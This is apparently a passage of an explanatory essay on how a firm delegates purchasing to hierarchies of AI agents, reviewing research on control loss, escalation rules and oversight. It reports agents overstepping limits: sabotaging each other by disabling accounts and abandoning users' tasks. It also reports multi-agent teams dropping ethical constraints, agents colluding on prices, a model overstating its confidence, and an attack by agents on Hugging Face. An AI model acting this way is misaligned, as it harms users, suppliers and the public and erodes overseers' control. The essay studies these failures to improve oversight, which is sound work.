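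A worker agent may treat each of these as an ordinary saving. The executive later reads that costs are down by 10.4%, but she made none of these choices and may never learn that they were made.

If she tries to settle them in advance with a rule, such as a ban on late payment, an agent still has to work out whether the rule covers a supplier that offers a discount for being paid later. A model of her preferences would not solve the problem either. If she has often squeezed suppliers, an agent that follows an accurate model of her preferences will squeeze them too, even where most people in the trade think it wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore treat learning a community's norms as a different project from learning one person's preferences.

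How the executive states the target also matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about jobs in which only some duties are easy to measure. A strong reward for those duties takes effort away from the others, so a weaker reward can be better. For example, paying teachers according to test scores encourages them to teach to the test. Costs are much easier to measure than working conditions, so instead of demanding a saving of exactly 10%, the executive might ask for possible savings of up to 10%, with a note of what else each one would change.

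Agents could also raise these questions themselves. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without considering whether they are right. For today's AI agents, this is roughly everything that does not break a firm rule. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request is permitted but ambiguous, and then to challenge it or ask a person. But if a hundred worker agents were asking questions, the executive would need rules about which ones should reach her, so she would have to work out which decisions are hers.

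### What to keep and what to delegate

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that bear on how to delegate it, including its complexity, cost and duration. Three are especially useful here: reversibility, subjectivity (how far success depends on preference rather than fact) and verifiability (how easily and cheaply someone can check the result). For the purchasing department, they suggest a division like this:

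| Decision | Subjectivity | Reversibility | Verifiability | What the executive does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much more to pay for safer conditions at suppliers | High | Low for anyone who gets hurt | Low | Keeps it |
| Whether to pay suppliers late | High | Partial, since the money arrives but trust may not return | High for dates, low for harm | Keeps it |
| Whether to accept a less durable spring | Medium | High until the firm sells the chairs | Medium, since tests measure wear but not what customers will tolerate | Delegates it with a minimum lifespan |
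| What price to agree with an audited supplier | Low | Low once the firm commits | High | Delegates it with a spending cap and a maximum contract length |
| How to lay out the internal supplier directory | High | High | High | Delegates it fully |
| How many chairs the firm is likely to sell | Low | High until someone acts on the forecast | High, but only afterwards | Delegates it fully |
| Whether an invoice matches a delivery | Low | High until payment | High | Delegates it fully |

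No single characteristic is enough to show that a decision has to come from a person. The layout of the directory is as much a matter of taste as anything in the table, but the executive can look at it and have it changed tomorrow, so she can delegate it. A price involves little judgement about values, but a signed contract is hard to undo, so she sets limits beforehand. The decisions to keep are those where success depends on values, the effects last, and a later check might not reveal the harm. Stakes also matter, and Tomašev and colleagues list them separately as criticality. If very little depends on a decision, she can delegate it even when it is subjective and hard to check.

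Someone has to fill in the middle columns. If a manager agent treats late payment as a routine matter of cash flow, the question never reaches the executive. Deciding what counts as subjective, or as serious harm, is also partly normative, so a person needs to sort the decisions, at least by category.

Dividing up the work can also hide a value choice. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that when a result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the system should keep splitting the task until it can check every piece. This suits software, where each piece of code can have its own automatic test. But a system asked whether a factory treats its workers decently might split the question into three checks: a valid certificate, a working week under 60 hours, and wages above the legal minimum. A factory could pass all three while its supervisors bully the staff. Tomašev and colleagues allow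 some parts of a job to be reserved for people, and the overall judgement about the factory should be one of them.

They also consider fully autonomous agents, which people would have to trust with moral decisions. They write that people may never allow this, because today's agents severely lack the ability to make such decisions.

### What people still decide at OpenAI

OpenAI delegates far more to agents than most firms do. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still set its research priorities, choose which ideas and findings deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, on the latest models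 it meant to deploy. It also writes that whether and how to pursue rapid self-improvement in AI should depend partly on informed democratic choices, which would put some of the authority outside the company.

These are mostly value judgements about which problems are worth solving and which risks are acceptable. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens. This is weak evidence about who sets the direction, since a decision to drop a project takes only a few words. Agents that run and analyse experiments also influence what people know when they choose between ideas. And OpenAI has an interest in showing that people are in control, which Fortune (2026) said the company "was careful to stress".

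People at OpenAI also step in during individual tasks. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Many of these may have been technical corrections, but a researcher who steps in that often has some chance of noticing a value choice an agent faces partway through a task. An executive with a hundred worker agents has much less chance of noticing one, and depends on her instructions keeping their intended meaning as they pass down to the agents at the bottom.

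## How instructions lose content on the way down

The worker agent that emails suppliers for the chair maker may never see the executive's original goal. Its task comes from a manager agent, which may include the price but leave out the labour audit. The worker can then follow its instructions exactly and still do something the executive has ruled out. Control loss is the share of the principal's intent that disappears as instructions pass down through levels.

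### Williamson's model

The economist Oliver Williamson modelled this loss in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If each hand-off keeps a fraction *a* of the intent, *k* hand-offs keep *a* to the power *k*. If each keeps 95%, about 86% of the intent remains after three hand-offs and about 60% after ten.

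*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's reasoning at length. Williamson relied partly on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or a drawing from one to the next. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, though people thought they had passed on everything important. A drawing of an owl became a cat after eighteen people had each copied the previous person's sketch. Williamson added that a superior with more people to direct gives each of them less detailed instructions. Both kinds of loss occur even if everyone wants the same thing, and conflicting aims make them worse.

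Fewer levels do not always mean less loss. Instructions reach a hundred workers in two hand-offs if every manager has ten subordinates, and in three if every manager has five. But a manager with five subordinates can spend more time on each. If that raises *a* from 90% to 95%, 86% of the intent survives the three hand-offs, compared with 81% for the two. If it raises *a* only to 92%, 78% survives.

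Williamson wanted to explain why firms stop growing. In his model, a new level multiplies the workforce by the span of control but multiplies useful output by less, because some of the work no longer serves the aim. Suppose every manager has ten subordinates, *a* is 90%, and a firm with two levels earns €1.30 after materials for each €1 of wages. With three levels it earns €1.17, with four €1.05, and with five €0.95. The wage bill grows tenfold with each added level, so total profit is highest with four. If wages fell by 20%, profit would be highest with six levels, and the workers would carry out 59% of what the person at the top intended, compared with 73% at four levels. Cheap AI agents could have the same effect, by making it profitable to run longer chains with less control.

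The model assumes that every hand-off loses the same share and that nothing lost ever comes back. The second assumption is reasonable if each level hears only from the level above, but written rules can break it. If the executive sends her rules directly to every worker, each of them reads her own words instead of a version passed down through managers. A worker three hand-offs away that misreads 5% of her message then keeps 95% of it, compared with the 86% that would remain if each hand-off lost 5%. Reviews can also break the assumption by restoring lost content. If a review restores half of what each hand-off loses, about 93% of the message survives three hand-offs.

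The economists Marris and Mueller thought that organisations with effective monitoring could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that monitoring cannot make a copy more faithful than its original. They are right, but a reviewer who has the original instruction can restore what a manager left out.

Williamson also kept *a* constant over time, but van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn let it vary. In their simulation, a boss with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions, gets worse answers and gives worse orders. They saw no collapse of control until they changed the model so that poor questions did disproportionate damage. After that change, control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs, each 100 decision periods long.

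### Twelve tasks that set profit against ethics

In Williamson's model, work that departs from the superior's intent is wasted. But if the part of an instruction that gets lost is a restriction, the work may look better to anyone who measures only cost or revenue. Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found this pattern when they compared teams of agents with single agents, all running Claude Opus 4.1, on twelve tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethics.

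Ten of the tasks went to a consultancy of manager, specialist and intern agents. The agents emailed one another, and a "communication director" wrote the final proposal. Each task resembles conduct that led a US federal agency to act against a company. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% within 18 months and mentions that its most profitable customers are often lower-income households and minority communities who refinance or pay late fees. This resembles the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending.

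The software team of project managers and coders was given the other two tasks. The first was to recommend 50 news articles that would get as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. The second was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

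Seven language models from different providers graded the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7, and Shen and colleagues rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. The business grade used criteria from consulting competitions. The ethics grade used eight criteria adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, so it measures how well a model keeps to its developer's standards, not ethics in general. The software tasks needed no judge, since Shen and colleagues ran the code on new data and counted views, costs, false articles and missed cases of sepsis.

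On average, the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agents. In the bank task, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. In one example, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed financial education and clearer fees. The team proposed looking for areas with household incomes below $45,000, designing loans around refinancing every 18 months, and keeping records to defend the plan to regulators.

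AI graders might simply reward cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also paid people to rate 74 of the proposals. The raters did not know which system had written each proposal, and they judged what would happen if a company carried it out. The teams averaged 0.38 for ethics and the single agents 0.72. The AI graders had given the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, a larger gap in the same direction. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters was recruited for expertise in ethics.

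Single agents also refused more often, and their refusals received very high ethics grades. When Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals, the gap on the seven-point scale fell from 2.92 points to 2.27. Refusals therefore account for about 22% of the gap, and the rest comes from what the agents proposed when they did the job.

### How the constraints disappeared

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two main explanations. The first is that splitting up a task narrows what each agent thinks about. Agents with broad roles in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, just did the work. Constraints tended to get lost unless someone had written them into the sub-task. A single agent, which could see the whole problem, considered ethics explicitly.

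In one run of the news task, the product document allowed at most 5% misinformation among the 50 recommended articles. The team's documentation kept the aim of limiting misinformation but gave the limit as 20%. A different agent wrote the ranking code, which put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first, so 88% of the team's recommended articles were misinformation. The single agent built in a penalty for misinformation, but 20% of its recommended articles were still misinformation, four times the original limit. The team's articles attracted 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's.

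The ranking code may simply have been a mistake, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that capability failures can cause alignment failures. But someone who looked only at the number of views would have thought the code was a success.

The second explanation is that agents that noticed a problem failed to stop the others. In the consultancy, agents with narrow jobs ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, and then left the senders out of later emails. The communication director therefore heard mostly from agents willing to go along with the plan. Some agents that objected were too helpful, and added caveats or compliance paperwork to a harmful proposal instead of rejecting it.

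Coders on the software team deferred to one another. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and sign off. Shen and colleagues think having a reviewer may even make agents less careful, because each assumes that ethics is someone else's job.

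### How far the result extends

The first version of the study was titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. The revised title uses "can be" instead of "are", which fits the evidence better because the gap depends on the model and the task. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety when acting as an agent. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's.

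| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

The ethics gap between single agents and teams nearly closed in two settings, but the teams' business advantage, which was the reason for having a team, nearly disappeared too. In the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of both single agents and teams by about 0.21, so the gap remained. A few consultancies running Opus 4.5 still produced proposals with very low ethics scores in the tasks about a car plant and an election campaign.

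Sonnet 4, another Claude model, showed gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's. The two OpenAI models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team. GPT-5-mini did better at business when working alone than in a team, partly because its teams often failed to send emails or format them correctly. Anthropic's constitution is a questionable standard for another company's models, so Shen and colleagues also graded the OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules. They found gaps in only some tasks, including the one about the bank.

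Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and found that the organisation's shape had only small effects on either score. The share of agents told to ignore ethics had a clearer effect. If loss compounded at every level, as in Williamson's model, hierarchies should have done noticeably worse. The study is therefore good evidence that dividing up work can remove constraints, but not that the loss follows his formula.

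Shen and colleagues also chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, and in the software tasks nobody could fully satisfy both. So the scores do not measure how often a team would go wrong in ordinary purchasing, where many orders involve no such conflict.

Shen and colleagues say that simple fixes based on review did not close the gap, but they give no figures for these trials, so it is unclear how much the fixes helped. They leave other remedies, such as agents that monitor the other agents and constraints on the whole organisation, to future work.

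### Orders that nobody questions

Some agents in the consultancy objected, but in other chains perhaps no agent would see a reason to. An agent doesn't scrutinise an order that falls within its zone of indifference, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that long chains make this worse. When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, each agent can act as an "unthinking router" and pass on a small mismatch with the original intent.

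Suppose the chair maker's executive asks for faster deliveries. The supplier manager tells its workers to favour firms that can deliver within ten days. One worker asks a supplier how it could meet that deadline, and the supplier offers to cancel its staff's leave. The worker accepts because the offer meets the target. Each instruction was harmless as written, but only the worker knew about the cancelled leave, and it had no instruction to take that into account.

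A longer chain gives more agents a chance to notice a problem. If each of four agents had an independent 20% chance of stopping a bad order, they would stop it 59% of the time. In practice the chance is probably lower, because agents further down often know less about the purpose of the work, and copies of one model tend to miss the same things.

Agents may also be reluctant to speak up. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience can keep junior crew from voicing concerns. An agent trained to follow instructions and please people may be similarly unwilling to challenge a manager agent. The gap can also lead a more capable delegator to overestimate what the other agent knows and leave necessary information out of the request. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons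 from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* noted that there was no evidence so far that any agent had tried to report or stop the others.

### Conformity, collusion and conflicting orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments in which its newer models, working in groups, made very similar decisions. When thirty agents began building a game at the same time, eighteen chose the same name for their copy of the code. In another experiment, agents shared a system with limited capacity, and each tried to get its jobs through by asking many times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* that conformity may affect values as well as habits.

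Agents can also coordinate without being asked to. Anthropic had three to eight agents act as sellers in a simulated market, where each paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices exactly by watching a public list. If the chair maker's suppliers all used such agents, her hundred buyers might in effect be negotiating against a single seller.

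Groups can lose facts as well as rules. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and those favouring the right one were scattered among them. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. If only one worker knows that a supplier uses an unaudited workshop, this may not come up when the workers discuss the supplier.

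Anthropic also gave three agents incompatible orders. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents began sabotaging one another, for example by disabling each other's accounts. Mythos 5 agents eventually reached a truce in 98% of runs, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or did not end.

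Agents can settle a conflict peacefully without preserving their original instructions. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see whose version ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. In doing so, the agents chose between their users' wishes, which they had no authority to do.

Putting one agent in charge may not solve the problem. Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a fantasy game and told some groups to take assignments from a chief-executive agent. This made little difference, and all the games were bad.

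### Attaching constraints and testing the whole

The executive can prevent some of this loss by attaching her constraints, in her own words, to every sub-task. Ordinary software can do this automatically, so manager agents don't have to pass them on. Each worker's instructions then include the labour audit, even if its job is only to compare delivery times.

The text alone may not be enough. The news team had a written limit on misinformation, but the ranking code did not implement it. Where possible, the executive should also turn a constraint into a check that blocks the work. For example, the ordering system could reject any purchase without a valid audit number for the factory that will make the springs. The reviewers on the software team usually ran whatever tests existed, so they would probably have run a test for misinformation too. For constraints that need an overall judgement, such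 as decent treatment of small suppliers, a person still has to review a sample of the work.

She also needs to test the organisation as a whole, because agents that behave well separately may not behave well as a group. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that conformity and collusion-like behaviour arise without instruction, and that safeguards on individual agents alone cannot prevent them. A useful test would repeat Shen and colleagues' comparison by giving the same order to the whole department and to a single agent on the same model. The order should contain a trap, such as a cheap supplier that passed its audit but sends the work elsewhere.

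One successful run proves little, because a fault that occurs in 3% of runs has about a one-in-five chance of never appearing even in fifty. The executive should therefore test many times and read the worst results as well as the average. She should also repeat the tests whenever the model changes, since the move to Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two settings but left it unchanged in the third. Even then, a test covers only the situations somebody thought to include. When a worker agent meets a situation that wasn't tested, the executive depends on the agent to recognise the problem and ask.

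## When an agent should stop and ask

If each of the hundred worker agents asked the executive one question a day, and each question took her five minutes, she would spend more than eight hours a day answering them. Every question also delays the answers to the others. But an agent that never asks will sometimes guess wrong, so the department needs a way to decide which questions are worth her time.

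### Agents that share one person's attention

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) treats the choice of when to ask a person as a scheduling problem. Each agent in the model has a task, such as a purchase, and lacks one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, the agent can search old records for the information, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send a question to a person, who is free in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. While its question is waiting, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer itself. A central controller makes all these choices, trying to minimise the total cost of delays, searches, interruptions and the time the person spends answering.

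How long an agent should search before asking depends on how likely the next search is to succeed. Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the answer, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

Suppose *p* is 0.6 and *α* is 0.5. The first search succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If it fails, either the answer is not in the records (probability 0.4) or it is there and the agent missed it (0.3). The failure therefore lowers the chance that it is there from 60% to 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. A second search would then succeed with probability 0.21, and a third, if the second also failed, with probability 0.14.

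Wang and colleagues consider an agent that has nothing left to do except find the information. They set a penalty of 1 for each period of delay, 1 for an answer and 0.1 for a search, and assume the person is free half the time. If the penalty for interrupting her is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. If it is 3, the agent should search once first, and if it is 8, three times. When the interruption penalty is low, the agent should also keep searching after it has asked, whenever she is busy, until five searches have failed, because finding the answer itself would save her time and end the wait.

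Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask its question sooner. If the agent still has to calculate shipping costs, the person in charge can answer while it calculates, whereas searching for the answer would delay the calculation. In one of their examples, an agent with no other work should search first, and the person has to answer half the time. With one unit of other work, the agent should ask immediately, and the person has to answer 75% of the time. An executive who judged agents by how rarely they asked would therefore sometimes favour the wrong ones.

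Wang and colleagues show that scoring each agent's question separately and answering the highest score first is not always optimal, even if the score reflects both the question's urgency and the chance that the agent will find the answer itself. In their example, purchase A is urgent, and there is a 75% chance that the records hold its answer. Purchase B is a quarter as urgent, and the chance is 10%. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A while B's agent searches. If purchase C is also waiting, which is less urgent still and which only she can resolve, she should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave her free for C in the next period. The wrong order costs only 0.6% more in the first case and 4% more in the second, so a simple score may still be good enough for a few agents.

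### The pairwise policy

Calculating the best plan exactly becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Wang and colleagues propose a substitute, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which finds exact solutions only for small problems, in which one task has a person to itself or two tasks share one person. Comparing these solutions gives the extra loss from sharing for each pair. Suppose the person is free half the time and two agents can do nothing until she answers, with each period of delay causing a loss of 4 for one agent and 1 for the other. She answers the more urgent question first, and the other agent waits two periods longer on average, so the extra loss is 2. To estimate future loss, the policy adds the losses for the single tasks to the extra losses for all the pairs. In each period it chooses the plan with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future loss.

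This policy is optimal when at most two pieces of information are still missing. When no search can succeed and the person has to answer everything, it costs at most twice the optimum. Wang and colleagues give no such general guarantee for cases where searching is still useful. But in 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and at most 1.87%. On average, it cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order.

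Most of that saving comes from choosing well for each agent, not from coordinating them. The pairwise policy saved just 1.1% compared with a version that ignored the queue. This saving grew with group size, from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Wang and colleagues also had language models carry out procurement tasks with a scripted person. When searches were expensive, coordination saved 11% on average if the person was free a quarter of the time, and nothing if she was always free. They ran only ten sets of tasks in each setting, and the results varied widely. Still, coordination should help most when an executive has many agents and little free time.

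The controller also needs values for *p*, *α* and how often the person is free. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, show that a system can learn similar quantities as it works. In their model, a chatbot tries each task first and passes its failures to a person's queue, and the system learns how well the chatbot and the person handle each type of task. Its total excess cost grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so the excess per task shrinks towards zero.

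### Agents that do not notice what is missing

Wang and colleagues' model assumes that every agent knows exactly what it lacks and never acts on a guess. It also assumes that the person's answers are always correct, although busy people make mistakes.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice that they need help. They took 300 programming and database tasks and created three to five gaps in each, for example by asking for the number of "quick" pit stops in a race without saying how short a stop must be to count as quick. Agents could not guess the answers or look them up, but they could ask a simulated person. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the facts, but 39% when it had to ask for the missing ones. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%. Opus 4.6's questions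 covered about 61% of the gaps, and GPT-5.3-Codex's covered about 14%. On the programming tasks, the best model solved only 9% when it had to ask.

Ordinary purchasing is probably easier, because every task in this test had several gaps and missing one meant failure. Developers have also released newer models since. But no scheduling policy can help with a question the agent never thinks to ask. Training may help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks. Another option is to take the decision away from the agent. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents made far fewer unnecessary requests for support under a separately learned rule than when they decided for themselves, and that the rule also limited how often they went without support they needed.

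### When more autonomy does no harm

Training an agent to ask less often might save the executive's time, or it might make the agent keep problems from her. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) work out when an agent's incentive to act alone is safe for the person. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. If the agent asks and she oversees, she can replace its proposed action or shut it down. In every other case, the action goes ahead.

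Their guarantee depends on two conditions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that whenever either player changes its own policy, its expected reward changes by exactly as much as a shared function called the potential. The person's expected reward is then the potential plus a part that depends only on the agent's policy. The second condition is that this extra part does not fall when the agent acts instead of asking, so the person gets no separate benefit from being asked.

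If both conditions hold and the agent gains 3 by acting instead of asking in some situation, the potential rises by 3 and the person's reward rises by at least 3. So a switch from asking to acting that benefits the agent cannot harm the person.

The second condition is easy to break. For example, an executive who learns about her suppliers from her agents' questions benefits from being asked, even when the agents would have decided correctly without her. Overman and Bayati treat both conditions as requirements for the designer to meet. The simplest way is to give the agent and the person the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and a small one for each question and each act of oversight. If their rewards differ from a shared one by up to *d* per step, the person can lose at most 4*d*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With *γ* at 0.99,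 that limit is 400 times *d*, so even small differences could matter over a long job.

Overman and Bayati also trained two versions of a language model, one to act as the agent and one as the person, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask at 99% of risky steps and 4% of safe ones. This shows that the two models can learn to coordinate, but no people took part, and the designers had decided in advance which steps were risky. The guarantee similarly depends on how "unsafe" is defined. If the chair maker's definition leaves out paying small suppliers late, an agent can pay them late without breaking either condition.

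### Where limited review does most good

The executive also has to review some work that no agent has asked about. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) models a workflow as a network in which the quality of each step depends on its inputs, and recommends correcting upstream first. Suppose the department's list of audited suppliers wrongly includes one supplier, and agents place forty orders with it. One review would be enough to correct the list, but catching the mistake at the payment stage would take forty, and by then the firm would already owe the supplier. Similarly, in Liu's experiments on software bugs, a strong model helped much more by directing the work than by reviewing it at the end.

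Azevedo also gives a formula for how much review a step needs. If agents get a share *s* of the work right, reviewers catch a share *c* of the mistakes in what they check, and the target is *t*, reviewers must check at least (*t* − *s*) / ((1 − *s*)*c*) of the work. With *s* at 55%, *c* at 65% and *t* at 80%, they must check 85% of the work. Reviewers who caught only half of the mistakes would miss the target even if they checked everything.

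Before giving the agents more autonomy, the executive should therefore find out whether the workflow can reach the required quality at all. Azevedo takes the best quality the workflow can deliver, then subtracts the required quality and an allowance for complexity, such as the number of routes agents can choose between. For a reconstructed software workflow, the result is 0.86 − 0.75 − 0.046 = 0.064. If quality falls by 0.012 per period, the workflow can run for about five periods before a person has to step in. If the required quality were 0.82, the result would be negative, and the workflow would fall short however the firm distributed the review. The firm would need better agents, better reviewers or a simpler process.

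She also needs to know how good the work is before anyone corrects it. If agents get 67% right and reviewers fix 70% of the mistakes, the finished work is 90% right. An executive who saw only the 90% might decide the agents no longer need much review, and quality would then fall towards 67%.

Azevedo tested the theory mainly in simulations that share its assumptions, including that reviewers always catch the same share of mistakes, so the exact numbers are unlikely to carry over to a real firm. The case for correcting mistakes early in the process is more general, but it doesn't cover mistakes made in the final step. If an agent adds an extra zero when it places an order, no earlier review could have caught the mistake, so the department still needs a check just before any step that nobody can undo.

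### Three rules for escalation

Each agent also needs a rule for when to ask. The executive could base it on the agent's stated confidence, for example by having the agent ask when it is less than 80% confident. She could base it on stakes and reversibility, so that the agent asks before committing the firm to more than €10,000 or for more than a year. Or she could base it on whether the decision involves a value choice she has not settled, so that the agent asks about anything that affects working conditions, late payment or durability.

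| Decision | Stated confidence | Stakes and reversibility | Value choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two €600 shipping routes; 60% sure which is faster | Asks | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Sign a two-year contract for gas springs; 95% sure the price is good | Goes ahead | Asks | Goes ahead |
| Pay a €4,000 invoice sixty days late; 99% sure it saves money | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Asks |
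| Let a supplier move an €8,000 job to an unaudited workshop for 12% off; 95% sure it saves money | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Asks |

The confidence rule sends her only the least important of these four decisions. It also relies on the agent's confidence being accurate. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a weaker AI agent that can hand its task to a stronger one, and finds that success depends on calibration. For example, a calibrated agent that gives itself an 80% chance should succeed about 80% of the time. Whether current language models are calibrated well enough is an open question.

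Even a well-calibrated agent may have a reason to misstate its confidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that earns a fee for every task a user gives it, whether or not it succeeds. The researchers prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user believed that the agent was honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate safely. They then put a language model in this position and told it its true chance of success each time. It claimed high confidence in 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. By their calculation, the distorted reports removed 68% of the benefit of delegating, and a user who fully understood the agent's incentive could recover less than a third of that loss. A purchasing agent earns no fee, but if its training rewarded finishing jobs without help, it would have a similar incentive.

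The rule based on stakes and reversibility doesn't need the agent to judge itself. Ordinary software can block a payment above €10,000 however confident the agent is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines this rule with the first, so that an agent escalates if its chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. But it counts every purchase as irreversible, which would send the executive all 200 of the department's daily orders. She therefore has to let agents place small orders alone, but small transactions can add up. An agent that pays 250 invoices of €4,000 late delays €1 million in payments without reaching the limit.

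The rule about value choices covers this case, but it is the hardest to put into practice. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes a similar rule, under which an agent escalates if an action is prohibited, if it is irreversible, or if the agent is unsure whether it is allowed. Late payment might meet none of these conditions, because no rule forbids it and the agent may have no doubts. The agent would have to recognise that the executive might object to something permitted, and Trinh and colleagues' results suggest that agents often miss much more obvious gaps. Automatic checks, like the one for audit numbers, would also help, for example by flagging any payment date after the due date or any change of factory. Value choices that nobody anticipated will still depend on the agent's judgement.

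The three rules work best together. Limits on stakes should come first, because software can enforce them without the agent's cooperation. Her list of value choices should come next, and apply even to small amounts. Stated confidence is useful for the remaining factual questions if someone regularly compares it with how often the agent was right. If these rules sent her questions about 10% of the 200 daily orders, and each took six minutes, she would spend two hours a day on them.

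She can cut that time by treating repeated questions as a sign that a rule is unclear. If ten agents ask about late payment in a week, one new rule could replace ten answers. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) similarly treats a high rate of agents declining to decide as a possible sign of missing tools or unclear policies. The protocol also lets an agent ask a question with fixed options and a default that applies if the person doesn't answer in time. For value choices, the default should follow what she has already decided, such as paying on the due date, because otherwise agents could start paying suppliers late when she is in a meeting and can't answer.

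When a question does reach her, she usually knows only what the agent put in it. If the agent describes the unaudited workshop as "additional production capacity", she may approve it in a few seconds. *Think Before You Act* recommends that each message describe the intended action, the rule that triggered the escalation and the agent's reasoning.

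## What people in charge can see, and what they miss

An executive who approves "additional production capacity" has the right to decide, which the economists Aghion and Tirole call formal authority. But the agent that chose those words had more influence on the outcome, and so had most of the real authority. Real authority comes from initiative and information, according to the summary of their 1997 paper in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026).

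Suppose the chair maker's executive has to approve all 200 of the department's daily orders and has time to look into ten. She has formal authority over every order. She also has real authority over the ten she investigates, because she can form her own view and overrule the agents. She has only a manager agent's summary of the other 190, and she usually does best to accept it, since the manager agent has read the offers and she hasn't. This is sensible as long as the manager agent's goals are roughly the same as hers, but it means the manager agent in effect decides 95% of the orders.

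The summary also affects which ten orders she picks. "Springs secured, 4% under budget" gives her no reason to look further, even if the supplier manager dropped a better supplier. To regain some real authority, she needs information that the manager agent did not select, such as the original emails for a random sample of orders. She then has to notice any problems in them, and recent studies suggest that people often don't.

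### Errors in plain view

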